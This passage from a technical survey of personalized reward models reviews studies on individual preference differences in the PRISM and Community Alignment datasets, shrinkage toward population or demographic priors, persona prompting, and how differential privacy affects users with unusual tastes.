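The extra weight raised accuracy by 0.7 points for the worst-predicted tenth of users, and by 0.4 points for the equivalent group among users in the training data. Both gains are smaller than the variation between runs. Concentrating training on the worst-predicted 10% of users, instead of the worst-predicted half, lowered overall accuracy and did not help the worst-predicted users.

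These low figures may partly reflect chance. If the model's true accuracy were 65% for everyone and each person had ten test pairs, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 37%. PRISM users have few test conversations each, so the worst-predicted tenth probably includes many ordinary people who scored low by chance, and no training method could help them much.

A high training loss can also mean that a user has unusual but consistent tastes, or that their answers contradict one another. Extra weight can help the model learn unusual tastes, but when the answers are contradictory it mostly teaches the model to fit noise. Support rates don't fully solve this problem, since random answers also get little agreement.

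### Protecting the worst-off group

Other remedies apply later, when the rewards are used to train a chatbot. Responses to some groups may get lower rewards because those groups are harder to please, and ordinary training can treat those responses as worse. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) compares each reward with the past average for users with similar preferences. This puts groups on a comparable scale, but it doesn't change how the reward model ranks responses for any one user, so it can't correct a reversed preference.

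MaxMin-RLHF trains the chatbot to raise the average reward of whichever group is currently worst off. It fits a separate reward model to each group, so it needs enough data from every group. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) tested it on film reviews with a simulated majority and minority. The minority had to make up about 20% of the population before its results came close to the majority's. Below that share, the minority's reward model was too inaccurate for the chatbot to learn what the group wanted.

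Their alternative is a low-rank model with shared features and one set of weights per group instead of per user. In their analysis, the error bound for a group's reward shrinks with the square root of the whole dataset's size instead of the group's own. For a group that supplies 1% of the data, this makes the bound ten times smaller, provided the shared features can represent the group's preferences.

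The table shows the minority's average score on two tasks. In the film task, the majority wants short reviews and the minority mostly wants positive ones. In the math task, the majority mostly wants short answers and the minority mostly wants guiding questions.

| Minority share | Film: separate models | Film: shared features | Math: separate models | Math: shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
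| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

In the film task, sharing features helped the minority at every minority size tested. In the math task, it helped minorities of up to 10% of the population but hurt those of 15% and 20%. As with shrinkage, other people's data helped most when the group had little of its own.

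## How much individual preference the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets reveal

The designer of a simulation decides how much its users disagree, so accuracy gaps between simulated majorities and minorities are weak evidence about real people. Two studies from 2026 looked for individual differences in data from real people. Reward Basis Decomposition, a method from November, gave each person their own reward weights, which did not improve predictions. PEBS, the shrinkage method for rating scales mentioned earlier, fitted each person separately and cut prediction error by 8.58%. The two results are compatible because PEBS mostly measures how people use a rating scale, while Reward Basis Decomposition measures which responses they prefer. It is unclear whether people's preferences differ so little or Reward Basis Decomposition could not detect the differences.

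### The two datasets

PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts in late 2023, mostly about their values or about controversial subjects. Up to four language models replied to each opening prompt (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). The participant rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded a number from 1 to 100 without displaying it. The conversation then continued with the top-rated model, and the participant rated two of its replies at each later turn. Any two replies to the same prompt with different ratings form a preference pair.

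Community Alignment, the larger dataset, contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). The median participant supplied 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM. Participants chose the best of four responses. The researchers had a single language model write several responses at once and told it to represent diverse values, so that the choices would reveal more about participants' preferences.

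### Separating shared from personal preferences

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, start from a low-rank reward model and split the weights of user u into two terms:

w(u) = w̄ + δ(u)

The population term w̄ is the same for everyone, and the deviation δ(u) is specific to user u. Weights can be negative, as in PReF. A penalty on large deviations pulls each user's weights toward the population term, much as a normal prior would. Setting every deviation to zero after training gives all users the same weights, and the resulting change in accuracy measures how much the deviations contributed.

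On Community Alignment, users' individual deviations from the population term contributed nothing measurable. Eldagla and colleagues used 200 English-language users with at least 50 preference pairs each and a median of 225. Removing the deviations changed accuracy on held-out pairs by −0.0007 ± 0.0019. The population term alone predicted about 67% of choices, compared with 64% for the ready-made reward model that supplied the features. That gain of about three points came from learning preferences the users shared.

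Removing the penalty entirely made no difference (−0.0012 ± 0.0024), which suggests that it was not shrinking real deviations away, even though the strength that worked best on validation data was the highest in the main search. Personal weights also did not help the 141 users with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250. However, training stopped once results on the validation data leveled off, which may itself have kept the deviations small.

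Eldagla and colleagues also tested the case that low-rank models should handle best. They froze the components and the population term, then used a few pairs per user to fit deviations for 60 new users.

| Pairs from each new user | Population term only | With fitted deviation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
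| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

Adapting to the new user never did better than using the population term alone. The losses were small and mostly within the variation between runs. With 5 or 10 pairs, the user's estimated deviations from the population term probably fitted noise.

On PRISM, reward weights fitted to a user's own pairs predicted that user's held-out choices about as well as weights fitted to a randomly chosen other user. PRISM has roughly a tenth as much data per user as the Community Alignment sample, so this result, taken alone, could easily be due to having too few answers from each user.

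### Checking that the method can find differences

A method that never finds personal preferences would produce the same results, so Eldagla and colleagues tested theirs on 60 artificial users to whom they had given strong and often conflicting preferences. In one test, a single set of weights for all users predicted 52% of choices, while each user's own weights predicted 91%. Averaged over several runs, a user's own weights were 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's.

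The other test used PRISM's real responses. Eldagla and colleagues erased the existing preferences along one direction in the numerical description of the responses, then gave one group of users an artificial preference and another group the opposite preference. With about 15 pairs per user, accuracy rose from 0.54 without the artificial preferences to 0.83 with them. PRISM therefore contains enough pairs per person to reveal a difference of this kind.

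However, the artificial preference was very strong, with an added signal half as large as the typical difference between two responses. Each description consists of 4,096 numbers. If real differences were spread evenly over them, a single direction would account for about 1/64 of the typical difference, and the added signal would be about 32 times larger than that. Real differences are less evenly spread, but the test still shows only that the method can detect a strong preference that divides the population into two opposing groups. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that the method could have missed weaker preferences, or ones that the descriptions encode differently. Even among the artificial users, it matched only about half to their own preferences.

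### A bug in earlier evidence

The study also weakens earlier evidence that PRISM contains usable individual preferences. Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe, their low-rank model, raised accuracy for new PRISM users from 61% to 71%. When Eldagla and colleagues ran the published code, they found that it stored each preferred response as plain text and each rejected response as a list. The rejected responses therefore had extra brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred response from the punctuation alone.

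Fixing this lowered LoRe's held-out accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, roughly the same as the ready-made reward model. LoRe's developers indicated in private correspondence that the bug had affected their published results. Those results were well below 98%, so it isn't clear how much of the reported ten-point gain came from the bug, but the gain is no longer good evidence for personalization.

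With the corrected code, LoRe did worse on Community Alignment than the ready-made reward model, which has no personalization. LoRe correctly predicted over 99% of its training pairs but only about 61% of held-out pairs, 3 points below the ready-made model. With a single component, which gave it less room to memorize, LoRe almost matched that model. Eldagla and colleagues attribute the gap between LoRe and their own method to regularization, meaning penalties that discourage a model from fitting noise.

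### Shrinking each person's use of the rating scale

PEBS uses the numbers that PRISM's sliders recorded instead of preference pairs. Raj first trains one pooled reward model, which gives each response a score r. For each person j, the method then fits a straight line that converts these scores into that person's ratings:

rating = α(j) × r + β(j)

Generous raters have a higher offset β, and people who spread their ratings over more of the scale have a higher slope α.

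PEBS next estimates how much the true slopes vary between people. The fitted slopes vary partly because of noise, so PEBS subtracts their average noise variance from their total variance to get τ², and uses zero if the result is negative. It then moves each person's fitted slope toward the population slope, using the earlier formula for ω with the noise variance of that person's fitted slope in place of σ²/n. It adjusts offsets the same way. On PRISM, the offsets had a variance of 115.7 between people, and the noise in a single rating had a standard deviation of 23.5 points. With these values, a person's own offset gets a weight of about 0.51 after 5 ratings, 0.81 after 20 and 0.91 after 50.

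The table shows the typical error in predicting held-out ratings from 1,394 participants.

| Method | Error in rating points | Compared with one line for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| No fitted line | 27.13 | 6.3% higher |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 | – |
| Separate line for each person | 23.73 | 7.02% lower |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 | 8.58% lower |

Most of the improvement comes from treating people separately, and shrinkage adds a little more. Shrinkage beat a line fitted only to the person's own data for 77.3% of people. The other 22.7% did as well or better without shrinkage.

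The gain fell to 5.88% when Raj held out whole conversations, so some of it came from predicting ratings in conversations the method had already partly seen. Most of the gain also required no knowledge of what people like, because knowing that someone rates generously helps predict their next rating, whatever the response is. Adjusting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, compared with 0.74% for adjusting only the slopes. The gain from offsets remained even after Raj shuffled the reward scores so that they were unrelated to the responses.

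This is why PEBS almost never changes which response ranks first. For two responses A and B, the difference between a person's predicted ratings is

α(j) × (r(A) − r(B))

The offset cancels out when two responses are compared, and a positive slope changes the size of the difference but not its sign. Only a negative slope would reverse the order, and after shrinkage just one of the 1,394 participants had one. PEBS picked the preferred response in 68.34% of pairs, the same as using a single line for everyone.

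The slopes do affect how confident the predictions are. The standard loss for predicted preferences, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, fell by 5.7% on average. It hardly changed for the median pair, so a minority of pairs accounts for the gain.

### Scale use and preference

Differences in how people use the rating scale can look like disagreement. *PEARL* (2026), a study of how preferences change over time, reports that the average ratings of 1,395 PRISM users have a standard deviation of 11.5 points, and interprets this as substantial disagreement between users. The offsets in PEBS have a standard deviation of 10.8 points, which would account for nearly all of that spread. Two users whose ratings average 80 and 50 may still prefer the same responses. Their averages may also differ because they asked about different things and received better or worse replies.

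Converting ratings into preference pairs removes a participant's tendency to rate everything higher or lower than others do, because each pair compares two ratings by the same person. Rating everything 20 points above the average therefore counts as a large individual difference in PEBS but as no difference in Reward Basis Decomposition.

Slopes are harder to interpret, because a low slope can mean either that a person uses only a narrow part of the scale or that the pooled scores predict this person's tastes badly. Someone whose tastes were the reverse of the population's would have a negative slope, but both studies found that such people are very rare. In the one-component version of Reward Basis Decomposition, 13 of 1,000 fitted users had reversed tastes. Both methods pull estimates toward the population, so the true numbers could be higher. A person can also have ordinary tastes overall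 and still disagree with the majority on a few questions that matter to them.

A later experiment with the same participants supports the view that personal preferences add little to shared ones. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of them back after two years to talk to four models without knowing which was which. One model was trained on everyone's PRISM ratings together, and another was personalized with P-RLHF. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the pooled model 4.33 points above the original model and the personalized one 5.78 points above it. Personalization added about 1.5 points, roughly a quarter of the total gain. The difference was statistically significant in the ratings but not in how often participants ranked each model first.

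### Differences that the data or the model may hide

A null result like that of Reward Basis Decomposition could mean that people want much the same things from a chatbot, or that they want different things but the data or the model cannot show it. At least four explanations of the second kind are plausible.

People can only reveal a preference if the responses they see differ in the relevant way. Zhang and colleagues give the example of users who write to a chatbot about a loss. Some would like it to affirm their faith and others would prefer a secular reply, but if all the candidate responses are secular, their choices can't reveal this difference. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people, who chose among responses written to express different values, and found that preferences varied widely within every country surveyed. Language models' responses expressed a much narrower range of values.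 For 60–80% of prompts, a set of four sampled responses contained none expressing traditional values, or none emphasizing economic and physical security.

They then labeled PRISM's original responses according to particular values and trained models on the result. The trained models expressed those values hardly more than the original models did. Models trained on deliberately varied responses to the same prompts beat the original models in about 70–90% of comparisons. This is a good reason to distrust a null result on PRISM, but a weaker reason to distrust the result on Community Alignment, which has more varied responses. However, two-thirds of Community Alignment's comparisons are not in English, and the test drew its 200 users only from the English part, so it left out much of the dataset's cultural variety.

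A prompt can also reveal what its author wants. Kirk and colleagues suggest that a pooled model may learn which responses suit people who ask certain kinds of questions. If people who ask for a prayer usually want a religious reply, the model can favor one without any other information about them. The population term would then include some individual preferences, and the personal deviation would add less.

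The model's features may not capture the tastes on which people differ. Eldagla and colleagues learned their components from the fixed features of an existing reward model. Barreto and colleagues also saw no gain from putting personal weights on a pooled model's features, even though their simulated users certainly had different tastes.

Other methods have found some individual preferences in the same datasets. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes the differences between responses with a few readable features, such as whether a travel answer recommends unusual destinations. On Community Alignment, giving each person their own weights on the more subjective features improved predictions of held-out choices, even with a few examples per person. On a version of PRISM selected for personalization, the P-GenRM model of Zhang and colleagues reached about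 65%, compared with 63% for a pooled model.

Selecting pairs for likely disagreement makes such gains easier to find. When Ryan and colleagues prepared PRISM for personalization tests, they kept only prompts that a language model classified as suitable and pairs on which five AI judges strongly disagreed. Without this selection, if most pairs contain one response that nearly everyone prefers, real differences in taste will barely affect average accuracy.

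Finally, an average can hide large gains for a few people. A 20-point gain for 1% of users, or two people in a sample of 200, would raise average accuracy by 0.2 points, about the same as the 0.19-point variation in the Community Alignment result.

### What each explanation means for atypical users

If people differ little, a model that treats everyone alike serves most of them well, and accuracy gaps as large as those in the simulations should be uncommon. But the few people with unusual tastes would have to give many more answers before the model reflected those tastes. If the spread between people, τ², were 0.05 instead of the 1 used in earlier examples, a person would need to give 80 answers instead of 4 before their own data counted for half of the estimate. If the developer sees no average benefit from the personal weights and removes them, giving more answers will not help.

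If people's preferences differ but the model doesn't capture the differences, atypical users are already getting wrong predictions that average accuracy doesn't reveal. Collecting more pairs of the same kind would not help them. They would need candidate responses that include what they want and features that distinguish those responses from the others. A developer who took the null result as proof that people agree would have no reason to provide either.

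The population term in Reward Basis Decomposition fails to predict about a third of choices. Some of these errors must come from participants' inconsistency. In PRISM-X, participants ranked their highest-rated conversation first only 68.8% of the time, although they rated and ranked the conversations in the same session. The other errors could come from individual taste, limitations of the model, or both.

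Asking people the same question twice would help separate taste from inconsistency without relying on a reward model. Suppose a group splits evenly between responses A and B. If everyone is indifferent and chooses at random, about half will change their answer the second time. If half the group firmly prefers A and the other half firmly prefers B, nobody will change. Asking only once would produce the same even split in both cases.

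More generally, let p be the probability that a given person chooses A. If repeated answers are independent, then

chance that two people disagree − chance that one person changes their answer = 2 × variance of p between people

so the difference is zero only if everyone has the same p. Community Alignment already includes 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged. Putting those prompts to the same people again, with the same responses, would show how much of their disagreement is real.

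## Demographic attributes and personal history as starting guesses

Before a user has answered anything, a personalized reward model relies entirely on its prior. The examples so far gave everyone the same prior, centered on the population mean. But a company may know a new user's age, country or profession, and could start from the average of people who share those attributes instead. This can help members of a small group whose preferences differ from the majority's, but it also starts people at the average of a group they may not resemble. Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that standard demographic attributes reveal little about individual preferences, and that a few of the person's own answers reveal more.

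### Shrinking toward a group mean

Suppose an attribute explains a share s of the variance in some taste. The average variance within a group is then (1 − s)τ², and the estimate for a person becomes

estimate = ω × own average + (1 − ω) × group mean

with

ω = (1 − s)τ² / ((1 − s)τ² + σ²/n)

The model shrinks each person's estimate toward their group's mean instead of the population mean. It also gives the person's own answers slightly less weight, because the group mean is a better guess.

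The value of an attribute can be expressed as a number of answers. A prior with variance τ² is as informative as σ²/τ² answers from the user. Knowing the attribute raises this to σ²/((1 − s)τ²), so on average the attribute is worth

(σ²/τ²) × s/(1 − s)

extra answers. With τ² = 1 and σ² = 4, as in earlier examples, an attribute that explains 10% of the variance is worth 0.4 answers, and one that explains half of it is worth four. This bonus stays the same as the user gives more answers, so it matters less and less.

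Raj tested how well six attributes of PRISM participants (age, gender, region, education, political orientation and English fluency) explained the two numbers that PEBS fits to each person's use of the rating scale. After a correction for running many tests, the only effect that remained was that of gender, which explained 1.8% of the variance in how high people's ratings were overall.

The offsets that measure this had a variance of 115.7, so gender accounts for about 2.1 and leaves 113.6. If men and women were equally numerous, each group's mean would lie about 1.4 points from the overall mean on a scale from 1 to 100. After five ratings, the weight on a person's own data would fall from 0.512 to 0.507, and switching to the group mean would move the estimate by about 0.7 points. Gender is worth less than a tenth of a rating here. (Part of the variance in fitted offsets is noise, so gender's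 share of the true variance may be slightly higher.)

This test concerns only how people use a rating scale, so the same attributes could still reveal more about which responses they prefer.

### What a group prior does for a small group

An attribute can be uninformative on average but very informative for a few people. Suppose preference for detailed responses has a population mean of +1 and a variance of τ² = 1, but a group that makes up 5% of the population has a mean of −0.5. Membership in this group explains only about 12% of the total variance, so for the average user, knowing it is about as informative as half an answer.

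For a typical member of the group, at −0.5, the benefit is much larger. The expected estimate has the right sign from the start under the group prior, whereas under the general prior this person had to give more than eight answers first.

But if tastes within the group are normally distributed with the remaining variance of 0.88, about 30% of its members prefer detail, and the group prior guesses wrong about them at first. A member at +0.25 would have to give ten answers before the expected estimate turned positive, while the general prior would have been right about this person from the start. The group as a whole still does better with the group prior, since the general prior starts out wrong about the other 70%, but the initial errors now fall on people who are unusual for their group.

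The example also assumes the company knows the group's mean. A panel of 60 raters would include about three members of this group. If each gave four answers, the standard error of the group's estimated mean would be about 0.8, more than half the distance between the group and the population. A careful modeler would therefore shrink the group's mean toward the population mean as well, which brings back some of the majority's pull. Combining attributes makes the problem worse because narrower groups have fewer members.

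### Attributes compared with a person's own record

Narrow groups can also make attributes look more informative than they are. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five datasets in which 2,614 people in the United States had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They trained a language model, with the architecture commonly used for reward models, to predict each person's ratings. One version received only the text, while others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number, or both.

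When the same people appeared in training and testing, the attributes improved predictions somewhat and the ID improved them much more. Adding attributes to the ID made no substantial difference. For people who were not in the training data, the attributes barely improved predictions over the text alone.

This is because many raters had a combination of attributes that nobody else shared. In the intimacy data, for example, only one rater was a male Pacific Islander aged 45 to 49 with no more than a high school education. The model could use such a description to identify the rater. The largest gains were for raters with unique profiles, and there was no consistent gain for those with common profiles. A developer who tested a demographic model only on its training users could easily mistake memorization of individuals for knowledge about groups.

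The evidence is mixed. Orlikowski and colleagues discuss a 2023 study by Eve Fleisig and colleagues in which attributes improved predictions of individual ratings, while IDs made them worse than using the text alone. The two studies used different datasets and model designs, and it isn't clear which difference matters.

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, tested only new people, on six datasets. They compared three descriptions of a person: demographic attributes, examples of the person's earlier ratings, and a short profile of the person's values that a language model wrote from those ratings. The examples were generally the most informative. The profiles kept over 70% of the examples' useful information on the four largest datasets. Demographics generally gave a small and statistically insignificant improvement.

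The exception was a survey of Americans' opinions, where political affiliation was highly predictive. A person's party nearly summarizes their answers to political questions, so a group prior on such topics could be as informative as several of that person's answers.

Sorensen and colleagues also grouped people by their ratings instead of their demographics. On a dataset about toxic chatbot conversations, knowing which of two groups a person belonged to gave 60% of the useful information in that person's example ratings, and predicted ratings better than the person's country did. One group was highly tolerant of offensive language, and the other was sensitive to potential harm. With four groups instead of two, each group had a similar mix of demographic backgrounds. Such groups make better shrinkage targets, but the system needs some of a person's ratings before it can place them in one.

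Attributes also predict a person's answers better when they are relevant to the question. Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) review work on predicting survey answers from descriptions of respondents in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*. They report that Park and colleagues predicted answers well from long interviews or detailed survey data, but much less well from age, gender, race and political ideology alone. In another study, the three past opinions most relevant to the question worked as well as demographics, ideology and 16 randomly chosen opinions combined. In a third study, on tasks with objective answers, adding irrelevant facts such as a name or favorite color lowered performance by up to 30 percentage points.

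### Language models as a source of group averages

A chatbot company can use persona prompting instead of calculating group means from data. It describes the user in the prompt and relies on what the language model has learned about such people. The implied group average then depends on the wording of the description as well as on the group.

In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 1,666 questions and writing tasks, and indicated the user's age, gender or race through a name, an explicit statement or an earlier conversation, each in two versions. Across more than 10 million responses, results from the different cues were highly correlated, but the differences between groups depended on the cue. Explicit statements produced larger differences than subtler cues did.

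In one example, a model answered yes to a health question when the prompt gave no information about the user. It answered yes only for a non-binary user when the prompt stated the user's gender in the third person, only for a man's name when the prompt gave a name, and for everyone after an earlier conversation. Doctors had checked that the right answers to the study's medical questions did not depend on such attributes, so none of this variation was useful personalization.

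A language model can also understate how much members of a group differ. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, asked five models to write self-descriptions as members of 15 groups defined by gender and ethnicity, using nine kinds of prompt. Descriptions of non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern people varied less than others and contained more words that set the group apart. Every prompt was in English, but up to 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic personas were not, compared with at most 0.8% for other ethnic groups.

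In the shrinkage formula, underestimating the variance within a group lowers ω. If a reward model had the same flaw, members of these groups would have to give more answers than others before the model gave their own preferences much weight. Lutz and colleagues did not test this, but they found that the flaw depends partly on the prompt. Introducing the person by name or through a short interview reduced stereotyping and brought simulated survey answers closer to real ones.

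Language models can adjust their answers to a user's demographics even when they see a conversation history instead of a profile. *Evaluating LLM Adaptation to Sociodemographic Factors* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,000 artificial conversations about careers, each written by a language model to match a profile with an age, education, job and nationality. Other models then answered 18 questions about workplace values after seeing either the profile or the conversation. Most models changed their answers with the user's age and education in both formats. Smaller models were less consistent between formats, and a model trained for step-by-step reasoning was the most consistent.

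However, a model can be consistent without being accurate. The conversations came from the profiles, so they included none of the ways a real person differs from the group. A model that responded to them exactly as it did to the profiles would get the top score, but doing the same with a real user would mean ignoring everything personal in the history.

### A language model's guess before the first choice

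The best direct comparison of starting guesses uses choices about products and travel. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) asked a language model to estimate a person's trade-offs, such as how much a Swiss traveler would pay to save an hour. They converted the answers into weights like those in a low-rank reward model, then used these weights as the mean of a normal prior, which they updated after each observed choice.

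They compared this with an uninformed prior, centered on zero, and a population prior learned with hierarchical Bayes from the choices of hundreds of other people. The table shows how often each predicted the choices of 100 test users per dataset before seeing any of their choices. The versions marked "with facts" also used what the dataset recorded about the person.

| Choice | Uninformed | Language model | Language model with facts | Population | Population with facts |
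|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 25.8% | 55.8% | 62.5% | 68.5% | 70.3% |
| London trips | 21.6% | 46.8% | 61.9% | 71.1% | 78.3% |
| Cars, United States | 33.6% | 56.5% | 52.3% | 64.0% | 64.1% |
| Cars, China | 36.3% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 50.5% | 50.1% |
| Electric or gasoline car | 48.5% | 55.9% | 53.5% | 65.8% | 66.0% |
| Beer | 35.1% | 40.6% | 48.2% | 46.1% | 54.0% |
| Credit cards | 51.0% | 65.9% | 62.7% | 74.1% | 74.5% |

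The language model's guess with facts beat the uninformed prior on every dataset, by 5 to 40 percentage points. The largest gaps somewhat overstate the guess's advantage, because the uninformed prior did worse than random guessing on the two travel datasets. The population prior with facts was more accurate than the language model on all seven datasets, though the difference on the beer dataset was not statistically significant.

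Most of the language model's advantage came from knowledge of the task, for example that people dislike long journeys and high prices. Facts about the person raised its accuracy on Swiss travel, London trips and beer and lowered it on the other four datasets, although only the loss on credit cards was statistically significant. The population prior also gained most from personal facts on London trips and beer.

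The London facts included car ownership and whether the person held a driving license, and the beer facts included the person's usual beer and how often they bought it. These are close to being past choices. The credit card data recorded only age, gender and income, which raised the population prior's accuracy by 0.4 points and lowered the language model's by 3.2. But knowing a car buyer's daily mileage and access to charging hardly helped either method, even though both facts are relevant to the choice.

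Arcanjo and colleagues also calculated how many people a company would have to survey before a population prior outperformed the language model's guess. On a measure that penalizes confident mistakes, it would take between about 6 and 40 people, depending on the dataset. On accuracy, it would take at most about 6, except on the beer dataset, where it would take about 65. A language model's guess is therefore most useful for a new product's first users. A company that already has preference data from thousands of people would probably do better to use that data.

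When asked for a plausible range for each number, the language model also gave ranges that were far too narrow. The researchers had to widen them about 16-fold before the prior adapted to users' choices as quickly as one with a fixed, wide spread. A company that used the original ranges would give users' own choices too little weight.

### How much history replaces the attributes

Several results suggest that attributes stop helping after only a few answers, though the exact number varies. In the London, beer and electric car datasets, the uninformed prior matched the accuracy of the language model's guess after one observed choice, even when that guess used personal facts. On Swiss travel, American cars and credit cards, the language model's guess still led by 2 to 4 points at the last step that all users reached. The population priors kept their lead over the uninformed prior for longer,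 so other people's choices continued to help after the language model's guess had lost much of its value.

*Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) compares attributes with a short history most directly. It predicted Reddit users' verdicts on other people's behavior from what those users had disclosed about themselves. Demographics worked better than any other kind of disclosure, but five of the person's past comments, chosen for their similarity to the new case, worked better still. Using many or all of the person's posts worked less well than using a few similar ones. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) cites a related 2021 result in which a model given only a few of a person's ratings of highly controversial texts clearly beat a general model.

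With longer histories, the attributes may add nothing. The people in Orlikowski and colleagues' training data had each given an average of at least 29 ratings, depending on the task, and adding their demographics did not substantially improve the model. But Sorensen and colleagues generally got their best predictions by combining demographics with a written value profile, so attributes can sometimes add information that a summary of past ratings leaves out.

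These are averages over users, and a person unlike their group needs more history than most to overcome a wrong guess. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people edit a readable profile of their values, so that someone could remove a mistaken assumption directly, which would be quicker than outweighing it one answer at a time. They also argue that it may be fairer to represent people by values they endorse than by groups they did not choose.

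## Differential privacy and users with unusual preferences

A personalized reward model predicts one person's tastes from other people's answers, and those answers can be sensitive. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of investment advisers whose ratings of AI-generated recommendations could reveal their strategies and attitudes to risk. A company can reduce this exposure with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a trained model may depend on any one person's data. The limit is the same for everyone, but it tends to reduce accuracy more for people with unusual tastes. Those tastes may appear in only a few people's answers, so the model would have to depend more on each person's data to learn them than to learn common tastes.

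### A limit on each person's influence

User-level differential privacy compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in the data of one user. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for every set O of possible models,

P(M(D) is in O) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in O) + δ

The procedure has to include some randomness, so the same data can lead to different models. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 1, one user's data can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, but with ε = 8 the limit is nearly 3,000 times. δ is a tiny allowance for cases in which this limit fails.

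Protecting all of a person's answers requires much more noise than protecting one. Zhang and colleagues analyze a simple method that randomly flips some of the recorded choices. At ε = 3, it can leave about 95% of choices unchanged when protecting a single answer, but only 51.5% when protecting 50 answers from one user, which is little better than replacing them with coin tosses.

Private training of neural networks usually adds the randomness during training instead. In each round, the system picks some users at random and works out how the model's parameters should change to fit each user's answers better. If a user's change exceeds a cap, the system scales it down to the cap, which is called clipping. It then adds up the changes, adds random noise to the total and uses the result to update the model. The noise is proportional to the cap because the cap is the most that one user can add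 to the total.

### How noise and clipping hide rare preferences

Suppose each user's contribution is capped at 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. If 1,000 users all push the model in the same direction by the full amount, their total is 1,000 and the signal-to-noise ratio is 100. For a taste that only 10 users share, the ratio is 1, and the noise reverses the update's direction about one time in six.

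The ratio depends on the number of people who share a taste, not their percentage of the population. A taste shared by 1% of people has a ratio of 1 among 1,000 users and a ratio of 1,000 among a million users, so a large company can offer privacy with less harm to users with unusual tastes. Training for more rounds doesn't help much, because keeping the same ε means the noise in each round has to grow roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, which cancels the benefit of averaging over them.

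Clipping, which caps how much each user's answers can change the model, adds to the disadvantage of users with unusual preferences. Once the model predicts common tastes well, typical users' answers produce only small changes, which fall under the cap. An atypical user's answers may produce a change of 20 before clipping, which a cap of 1 reduces to one-twentieth of its size.

### Evidence from other tasks

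No study appears to have measured how differential privacy affects typical and atypical users of a personalized reward model. The evidence comes from other tasks. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) found that training with differential privacy reduced accuracy most for underrepresented groups, including darker-skinned people in a face dataset and writers of African-American English in a set of tweets.

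Their most detailed experiment used images of handwritten digits. They cut the training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 of each other digit. Without privacy, the model recognized 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s. Clipping alone or noise alone lowered accuracy on 8s to 93%. With both, at ε = 6.23, it fell to 77%, while accuracy on 2s was still 98%. Longer training did not close the gap. After 60 passes through the data, the gradients for 8s were still about ten times as large as those for the other digits, but clipping and noise kept the model from learning from them.

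In another experiment, they trained a model to predict the next word in posts by 80,000 Reddit users, protecting each user's posts as a whole but with a weaker privacy guarantee. Overall accuracy was about 18% with or without privacy. But the private model was less accurate for people with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words, more accurate for those with the smallest vocabularies and about equally accurate for those with the largest. These differences didn't show up in the average because the private model mostly learned very common words, which account for most correct predictions.

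Later studies mostly confirmed the effect. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) reviews work that found the effect even with small imbalances between groups and weak privacy guarantees. It can also affect a majority group if that group's data are more complex. De Oliveira and colleagues (2023) disputed the usual explanation, arguing that the effect appears mainly when researchers reuse settings, such as the learning rate, chosen for non-private models.

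Demelius and colleagues tested this on six datasets. When the private model reused the non-private model's settings, privacy widened the accuracy gap between groups on four of them. Choosing new settings for the private model removed the added gap on only one of those four and narrowed it on another. Privacy also widened the gap in how well the model ranked cases, which is closer to what a reward model does, on four datasets, but not the same four.

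Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) report a more hopeful result in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*. Their private medical image classifiers, built from large pretrained models, had no larger gaps between demographic groups than non-private ones. Reward models also start from pretrained models, so they might benefit too. But Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's face classifiers were also pretrained, which suggests that pretraining isn't always enough.

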